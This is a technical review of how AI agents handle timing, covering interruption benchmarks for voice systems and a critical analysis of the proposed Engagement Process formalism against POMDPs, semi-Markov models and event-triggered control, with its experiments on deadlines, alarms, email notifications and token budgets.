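At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, an agent that takes 2 seconds to stop talking says another five words after the user says "stop". Models that stop sooner also tend to stop when they shouldn't. One plausible reason is that "mm-hm" and "wait" can take a moment to tell apart, but the models differ in many other ways too. In *TurnBench* (2026), the best of 14 systems detected 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of about one second. According to a finding from the same benchmark, cited by He and colleagues, human speakers typically begin 151 milliseconds before the other person has finished, so they must be predicting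 the end.

Models are much worse at changing what they are already saying. When a user asked for a shorter or simpler answer, the models in Dong and colleagues' test usually kept talking, as they should, but they shortened or simplified the answer in only about 5% of those cases.

Network delay can make a voice system's timing look better than it is. In one test by He and colleagues, the user pauses for 1.5 seconds mid-sentence, and the system fails if it starts talking during the pause. OpenAI's GPT-Live scored 86% on timing overall, but 56% after the researchers subtracted a delay of about 1.5 seconds, probably because replies that began during the pause had reached the user after it ended. The other commercial systems don't report their servers' clocks, so the researchers couldn't correct their scores in the same way.

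## Is a new formal model needed, or is a larger state enough?

Augmented states, semi-Markov models and penalties for thinking time each handle one kind of timing mismatch. In May 2026, Li and colleagues proposed the Engagement Process to handle all of them. They acknowledge that a POMDP with a large enough state can express the same problems, so the case for their model depends on whether it makes timing easier to describe or to learn.

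### Separate sets of actions and observations

An Engagement Process (EP) divides time into numbered ticks, whose length the designer chooses. It is a tuple (S, A, Y, F, O, U):

- S is a set of states. A state includes everything still under way, such as a payment that hasn't cleared.
- A is a set of actions. At tick t the agent starts a set of them, Aₜ, which may be empty or contain several.
- Y is a set of possible observations. The set Yₜ that arrives at tick t may also be empty or contain several.
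- F is the transition function. F(s′ | s, Aₜ) is the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agent starts the actions in Aₜ. The state can change even if Aₜ is empty.
- O is the observation function. O(Yₜ | sₜ) is the probability that exactly the observations in Yₜ arrive in state sₜ.
- U is the utility function. It gives the reward uₜ for state sₜ and actions Aₜ, and can include charges for thinking, sensing or interrupting.

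A function φ condenses the agent's history, (A₀, Y₁, u₀, …, Aₜ₋₁, Yₜ, uₜ₋₁), and the current tick into an information state wₜ. This might be a belief state, the text of a conversation or a list of unfinished tool calls. The policy π(Aₜ | wₜ) gives the probability of each set of actions. As in an MDP, the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

An agent that keeps track of ticks can learn from the absence of a message. Suppose 10% of payments fail without any message, and 95% of successful payments are confirmed within 20 seconds. If no confirmation has arrived after 20 seconds, the probability of failure rises from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%.

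### The ticket purchase in the new notation

With ticks of one second, the purchase of the train ticket looks like this (∅ is the empty set):

| Tick | Observations Yₜ | State sₜ | New actions Aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {screenshot: 46 euros} | Price 46 | ∅ |
| 1 to 4 | ∅ | Price 46 | ∅ |
| 5 to 7 | ∅ | Price 58 | ∅ |
| 8 | ∅ | Price 58 | {click "buy"} |
| 9 to 11 | ∅ | Payment pending | ∅ |
| 12 | {"stop"} | Payment pending, 8 seconds left | ∅, though {cancel} is possible |
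| 13 to 19 | ∅ | Payment pending | ∅ |
| 20 | {confirmation} | Payment complete | ∅ |

In the loop's record, "stop" came after the confirmation. Here it appears at tick 12, in a state where a cancellation might still work. The price rise appears as a change of state with no observation. This describes the problem correctly but doesn't solve it, because the assistant still has to look at the page again.

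The notation also doesn't account for the time the assistant spends thinking. A policy chooses a set of actions at every tick, so in the model the assistant could finish its reasoning and click at tick 0. The designer has to add the delay explicitly, for example by representing thinking as an action whose result arrives 8 ticks later.

### Getting the standard models back

With one instantaneous action and exactly one observation o per tick, an EP reduces to a POMDP. In an appendix, Li and colleagues give the belief update for this case as

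b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where the sum is over all states s, and η scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the usual update for a POMDP, with one small difference. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, an observation can depend on the action as well as the new state. In an EP it depends only on the state, so the designer may have to store the last action there.

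For a semi-Markov model with options, one action starts an option, and the state records that the option is running. F then advances both the environment and the option at each tick. The designer forbids the agent from starting another option until a flag in the state shows that this one has ended. Without that ban, the agent can receive an observation halfway through an option and respond to it.

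### Every Engagement Process is also a POMDP

The conversion works in the other direction too. If we treat each permitted set Aₜ as a single action and each possible set Yₜ as a single observation, then F is an ordinary transition function, O is an ordinary observation function, and the expected value of U is an ordinary reward function. The empty action set becomes the action "do nothing", and the empty observation set becomes the observation "no news".

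Li and colleagues put this more mildly, writing that EP "does not seek greater state-space expressivity than augmented POMDPs". EP also relies on a larger state, because it keeps pending calls, running actions and delayed effects in sₜ. It is better understood as a way of organizing a larger state than as an alternative to one.

Dividing time into ticks also adds steps to a problem. The purchase takes 21 one-second ticks, and nothing happens on most of them. With a robot's 20-millisecond steps, it would take about 1,000. A semi-Markov model can cover the whole payment with one decision, but the agent then can't react to "stop". The number of possible sets of actions also grows quickly, since ten actions can form 1,024 sets unless the designer rules most of them out.

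### Earlier models without fixed steps

Models with unsynchronized events already exist. In *A formalism for stochastic decision processes with asynchronous events*, Younes and Simmons (2004) proposed the generalized semi-Markov decision process and wrote that asynchronous models were "often overlooked in AI literature". In their model, several events can be pending at once, each with its own distribution of waiting times. The next price change, the user's next message and the bank's confirmation would be three such events.

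Alt, Schultheis and Koeppl (2020), in *POMDPs in Continuous Time and Discrete Spaces*, added hidden states. In their model the state changes at random moments, and observations arrive at other random moments. As long as nothing arrives, the belief changes smoothly:

dπ(x, t)/dt = Σ Λ(x′, x) π(x′, t)

Here π(x, t) is the probability of state x at time t, Λ(x′, x) is the rate at which the state switches from x′ to x, and the sum is over all x′. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule revises the belief. Suppose the ticket price rises at an average rate of 0.05 per second and never falls back. After 8 seconds of thinking, the probability that the price in the screenshot is still correct is e^(−0.05 × 8), or 67%. An EP with one-second ticks and a 5% chance of a rise at each tick gives 66%, so the ticks reduce accuracy only slightly in this example.

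Alt and colleagues chose continuous time partly because a model with discrete steps needs "pseudo observations" for the moments when nothing arrives. EP's empty observation sets are pseudo observations of this kind. Alt and colleagues also criticized an older partially observable semi-Markov model in which observations can arrive only when the hidden state changes. An agent in that model couldn't take a screenshot between those changes.

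The paper's own model doesn't cover everything either. The equations it solves assume that observations arrive at a constant average rate, which doesn't fit a tool result that arrives because the agent asked for it. The model also assumes that the agent takes no time to choose an action from its belief. The paper tests the method only on small example problems.

Control engineers have a related idea called event-triggered control, in which a controller acts when something happens instead of at fixed intervals. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, analysed a number x that drifts at random and should stay near zero. One controller corrected x at fixed intervals. The other waited until x had moved a distance d from zero. When both made the same number of corrections on average, the first controller's average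 squared error was 4.7 times the second's.

This comparison counts corrections but not the effort of watching x between them. Åström and Bernhardsson therefore also calculated the error when a program checks x at short regular intervals and acts only when x is past the limit. With 100 checks per correction, their formula gives an error about 5% larger than with continuous watching. *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions* (2026) presents rules of this kind designed to outperform the best controller that acts at a given fixed interval.

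Other researchers have put timing into the state and then used ordinary methods. In *When to Sense and Control?*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) let an agent choose both an action and how long to hold it, with a penalty for each interaction. They showed that this continuous-time problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose state also includes the time left and the reward so far, so standard learning algorithms can solve it. When the task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it, a penalty of 0.1 per interaction cut the number of interactions from 200 to 24. The agent used long pushes on the way up and frequent corrections at the top. But it observes nothing between interactions, so it couldn't respond to a user who said "stop" during that time.

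*Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Update Interval Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a controller that plans several moves ahead and must decide when to replan. This decision problem is also an ordinary MDP once the state includes the time since the last plan.

### What a separate notation could still add

A new formal model may be useful even if a larger state can express the same things. Programmers could write any program in machine code, but they use higher-level languages because these prevent mistakes and save work. Li and colleagues make a similar case for EP. A designer could describe slow thinking, late results and interruptions in one language instead of three. EP would also give a learning program timing information that a hand-built state might leave out.

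They also want designers to use the same notation inside the agent. A robot's planner can treat a command to the navigation controller as an action and the controller's reply as an observation, and the controller can treat its motors the same way. Zhao and colleagues likewise dropped the single global time step in Retriever, but they also built software that runs the connected parts.

A specialized model can also help with learning if it has structure that an algorithm can use. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) studies problems in which the agent sees the state only when one of its actions triggers an observation. As with delays, the number of augmented states becomes very large. But from any observed state, a given policy follows one sequence of actions until the next observation, which reveals the full state, and a new sequence then begins. The learner can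 therefore work with whole sequences instead of treating every possible history as a separate state.

EP is too general to offer a shortcut like this, because an observation in an EP may reveal everything, something or nothing. Li and colleagues leave learning algorithms designed for EP to future work and use standard ones in their experiments, so these experiments are the main evidence that the notation has a practical benefit.

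### Training an agent as if thinking were free

In the simplest experiment, the agent gets one task with a deadline of 0.3, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds. It chooses one of five ways of thinking, which take between 0.2 and 5 seconds. The slower ones are more reliable. On a task of medium difficulty, the fastest succeeds 15% of the time and the slowest 81%. A success earns 4 points, and a failure or a missed deadline loses 2.

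Li and colleagues trained two agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each choice from experience. During training, the clock kept running while one agent chose an action but paused while the other did. They then tested both agents with the clock running during these choices.

| Clock during training | Missed deadlines | Successes | Average points | Used the slowest way of thinking |
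|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs while the agent thinks | 0.0% | 46.7% | 0.80 | 21.2% |
| Stands still | 79.0% | 16.1% | −1.03 | 93.6% |

The 79.0% figure follows almost directly from the set-up. The slowest way of thinking takes 5 seconds, which is longer than four of the five deadlines, so an agent that always uses it will miss about 80% of deadlines. The second agent had no reason to learn to do anything else.

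In a longer version with ten tasks in a row, time spent on one task makes the next ones late. The agent trained with a running clock missed 3.7% of deadlines, and the other agent missed 88.9%.

These results show that an agent should train with a running clock, which agrees with Schneider and colleagues' findings on real-time training. They don't show a need for a new formal model. The single-task version has one decision per episode, so it is an ordinary one-step MDP. Its state is the deadline and the difficulty, and choosing a way of thinking that is too slow gives a reward of −2. For the longer version, the designer only has to add the current time to the state.

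### The right to interrupt a patrol

In the patrol experiment, an agent visits four checkpoints at the corners of an 8-by-8 grid. Handling a checkpoint takes 20 ticks and earns 1 point. Alarms go off at distant checkpoints and expire after 14 to 22 ticks. Resolving an alarm earns 25 points, and letting it expire loses 20.

The EP agent could drop what it was doing at any tick, and it resolved 90.9% of alarms. The loop agent resolved 51.5%. Both responded to alarms in the same way once they had decided to go, and the loop agent was slower only because it had to finish its current checkpoint before it could decide.

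Given these rewards, breaking off a checkpoint to respond to an alarm is nearly always right. Sutton and colleagues' interruption theorem also predicts a gain when interrupting has no penalty. The experiment measures how much the agent gains from being able to interrupt in this grid.

A second version is more informative because some of the baseline agents can also interrupt. Handling a checkpoint now has two or three phases, and interrupting a phase loses points. Li and colleagues hand-wrote two sets of rules for when to interrupt. The simple set uses the phase and the time left on the alarm. The detailed set also uses the distance, the progress of the current phase and the points lost by stopping.

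| Agent | Alarms resolved, two phases | Alarms resolved, three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Loop, decides only between phases | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Simple rules | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Detailed rules | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| EP, learned | 62.8% | 62.4% |

The detailed rules already achieve most of the improvement over the loop agent. The EP agent is an ordinary Q-learner with an augmented state made up of the alarm's urgency, the current phase, the time left in that phase and the distance. Its remaining lead is therefore evidence that learning beat the researchers' hand-picked thresholds. Each learned agent was trained only once, and the published uncertainty ranges don't cover differences between runs.

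### Emails during a long writing task

The next experiment introduces a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which decides what to do with emails that arrive while an assistant writes a workplace document. About 18 emails arrive over 90 units of simulated time, and the model can, for example, handle each one now or set a reminder. The most urgent 40% have deadlines 5 to 15 units after they arrive. The document's text is prepared in advance, and the program replays it at 0.05 units per token so that writing takes time.

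Li and colleagues compared three ways for the assistant to learn about emails. The loop assistant saw them only after finishing a piece of the document. The polling assistant also checked every 15 units while writing. The EP assistant got a notification when an email arrived and could interrupt its writing. The table shows the share of emails that missed their deadline, with 1,000 episodes per cell.

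| Assistant | Document in one long piece | Document in shorter pieces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 59.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Polling | 42.6% | 44.4% | 43.5% |
| Notification (EP) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 31.0% |

The ranking stayed the same when Qwen3.5-Plus replaced DeepSeek-V3.2. Notifications hardly slowed progress on the document, which reached at least 98% of its target in every case. These results are good evidence for telling an agent about news promptly.

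The plain loop also improved by 13 percentage points when the document arrived in shorter pieces, and then did almost as well as polling, so a designer can get part of the benefit just by ending actions sooner.

The gap between polling and notification depends heavily on the polling interval, and Li and colleagues report results for only one. With 15 units between checks, an urgent email waits 7.5 units on average, and about a third of urgent emails expire before the next check. Those expired emails are 13% of all emails, which is close to the actual gap of 12.5 points, although queues and the model's decisions also affect the result. Checking email and returning to the document takes 0.2 units, so polling every 3 units would use about 6% of the assistant's time. The average wait would fall to 1.5 units, and no email would expire before the next check.

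### Cooking while teaching mathematics

The fourth experiment puts a language model in charge of a kitchen while it tutors a student. Every token of tutoring takes one tick, as does every token the model writes to make decisions. A timer or whistle signals when a dish needs attention. Critical dishes have a short window, while others stay warm for a while. The model earns 5 points for each good dish and each completed tutoring problem, and loses points for elapsed time, switching tasks and checking.

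Li and colleagues compared four versions, each using DeepSeek-V3.2. In the loop version, signals reached the model only after a stretch of tutoring ended. The polling version checked for signals every 40 ticks. In the reflex version, the program responded to a signal immediately, following a fixed rule, and then returned control to the model. In the EP version, the signal interrupted the tutoring and the model decided what to do.

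| Version | Success with a single dish | Critical dishes, several at once | Total points, several at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 26.6% | 74.5% | 19.7 |
| Polling | 92.2% | 71.8% | 19.0 |
| Reflex rule | 93.8% | 91.3% | 21.2 |
| EP | 93.8% | 93.6% | 21.3 |

With several dishes, the reflex rule came within 2.3 percentage points of EP on critical dishes. With only 72 test cases, the uncertainty was about 4 to 5 points either way, so this difference is inconclusive. In cases designed to force repeated interruptions, the reflex rule earned slightly more points than EP. Noticing the signal immediately seems to matter more than which method chooses the response.

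Polling scored fewer total points than the plain loop, though the difference is within the uncertainty. It didn't raise the total even though it cut the average delay before the model saw a signal from 74 ticks to 18. In one example, two critical dishes needed attention between checks and the model missed both. Polling did best on the dishes that stay warm, where a late response is good enough.

In the loop version, the model could have tutored until just before a dish was likely to be ready, then gone back to the stove. Like every other version, it could limit a stretch of tutoring to a chosen number of tokens, and the prompt listed when each dish was likely to be ready. But with a single dish, it switched between kitchen and tutoring exactly twice in each of the 128 cases, which suggests it never stopped partway through a problem to look after the dish. A model that plans better might close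 much of this gap inside the ordinary loop.

### Rewarding answers that come in time

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on difficult mathematics problems. Each problem had a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and an instruction that matched the budget. The instruction for the smallest budget was "Now time is urgent, please give me an answer immediately." They rewarded one version of the model only for correct answers within the budget, and two others for any correct answer, with a limit of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens during training.

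The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version answered correctly and within the budget.

| Training | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Correct answers, limit of 16,000 | 3.7 | 28.0 | 39.3 | 66.9 |
| Correct answers, limit of 8,000 | 28.4 | 55.7 | 69.6 | 79.5 |
| Correct answers within the budget | 73.3 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 78.3 |

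At the smallest budget, the version with the budgeted reward reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the version with the 8,000-token limit. Without a budget, their accuracy was similar, at 76.5% and 78.6%. So the budgeted reward taught the model to be brief, with little loss of accuracy at the smallest budget. At 2,000 tokens the loss was larger, with an accuracy of 69.1% compared with 77.2%.

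The model also wrote more when it had more time, but the reported amounts conflict. The main results give an average of 421 tokens at the smallest budget and 1,409 at the largest, while the detailed results give 472 and 1,124.

The comparison tests whether a model learns to stay within a budget when its reward depends on doing so. The other versions received the same instruction to hurry but no reward for following it. No observation arrives while the model reasons, and no action is pending, so most of EP goes unused. A developer could use the same reward without the new notation.

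### How to separate the notation from the information

In all these experiments, the version with the new notation also had something else that a baseline lacked, such as a running clock, earlier news, the right to interrupt or a reward for speed. Åström and Bernhardsson faced the same problem in 1999, because their two controllers differed in more than timing. The periodic one applied a steady push between measurements, while the event-based one reset x to zero with a sudden pulse. They therefore calculated a third case, a periodic controller with pulses. If h is the average time between corrections, the average squared errors are:

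| Controller | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Fixed intervals, steady push | 0.79h |
| Fixed intervals, pulses | 0.50h |
| Event-based, pulses | 0.17h |

With pulses in both cases, the error was still 3 times as large with fixed intervals. Most of the 4.7-fold difference therefore came from acting at the right time, and a factor of about 1.6 came from the pulses.

A test of EP needs the same kind of middle case, so it would compare three agents. The first would be a plain loop that receives new information only between actions. The second would use an ordinary POMDP whose state includes the clock and all pending actions, with "do nothing" and "interrupt" available at every tick. The third would use EP with the same ticks, events, rewards and learning algorithm. The difference between the first two would measure the value of information and interruption, and the difference between the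 last two would measure the value of the notation.

For a learner such as Q-learning, the second difference should be zero, because the two agents face the same POMDP under different names. It may not be zero for a language model, whose decisions can depend on how a prompt presents the facts. Researchers could test this by giving one model a timestamped log of events and another a summary of the current state with a list of pending actions, with the same facts in both. Any polling agent in the comparison should have a well-chosen polling interval, and each learned agent needs several training runs.

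Testing the claim that EP makes modules easier to reuse would require a separate experiment. Developers would build the same agent in both notations, then replace a module or connect a new sensor. The experiment would measure how long the change takes them and how many timing errors they introduce.
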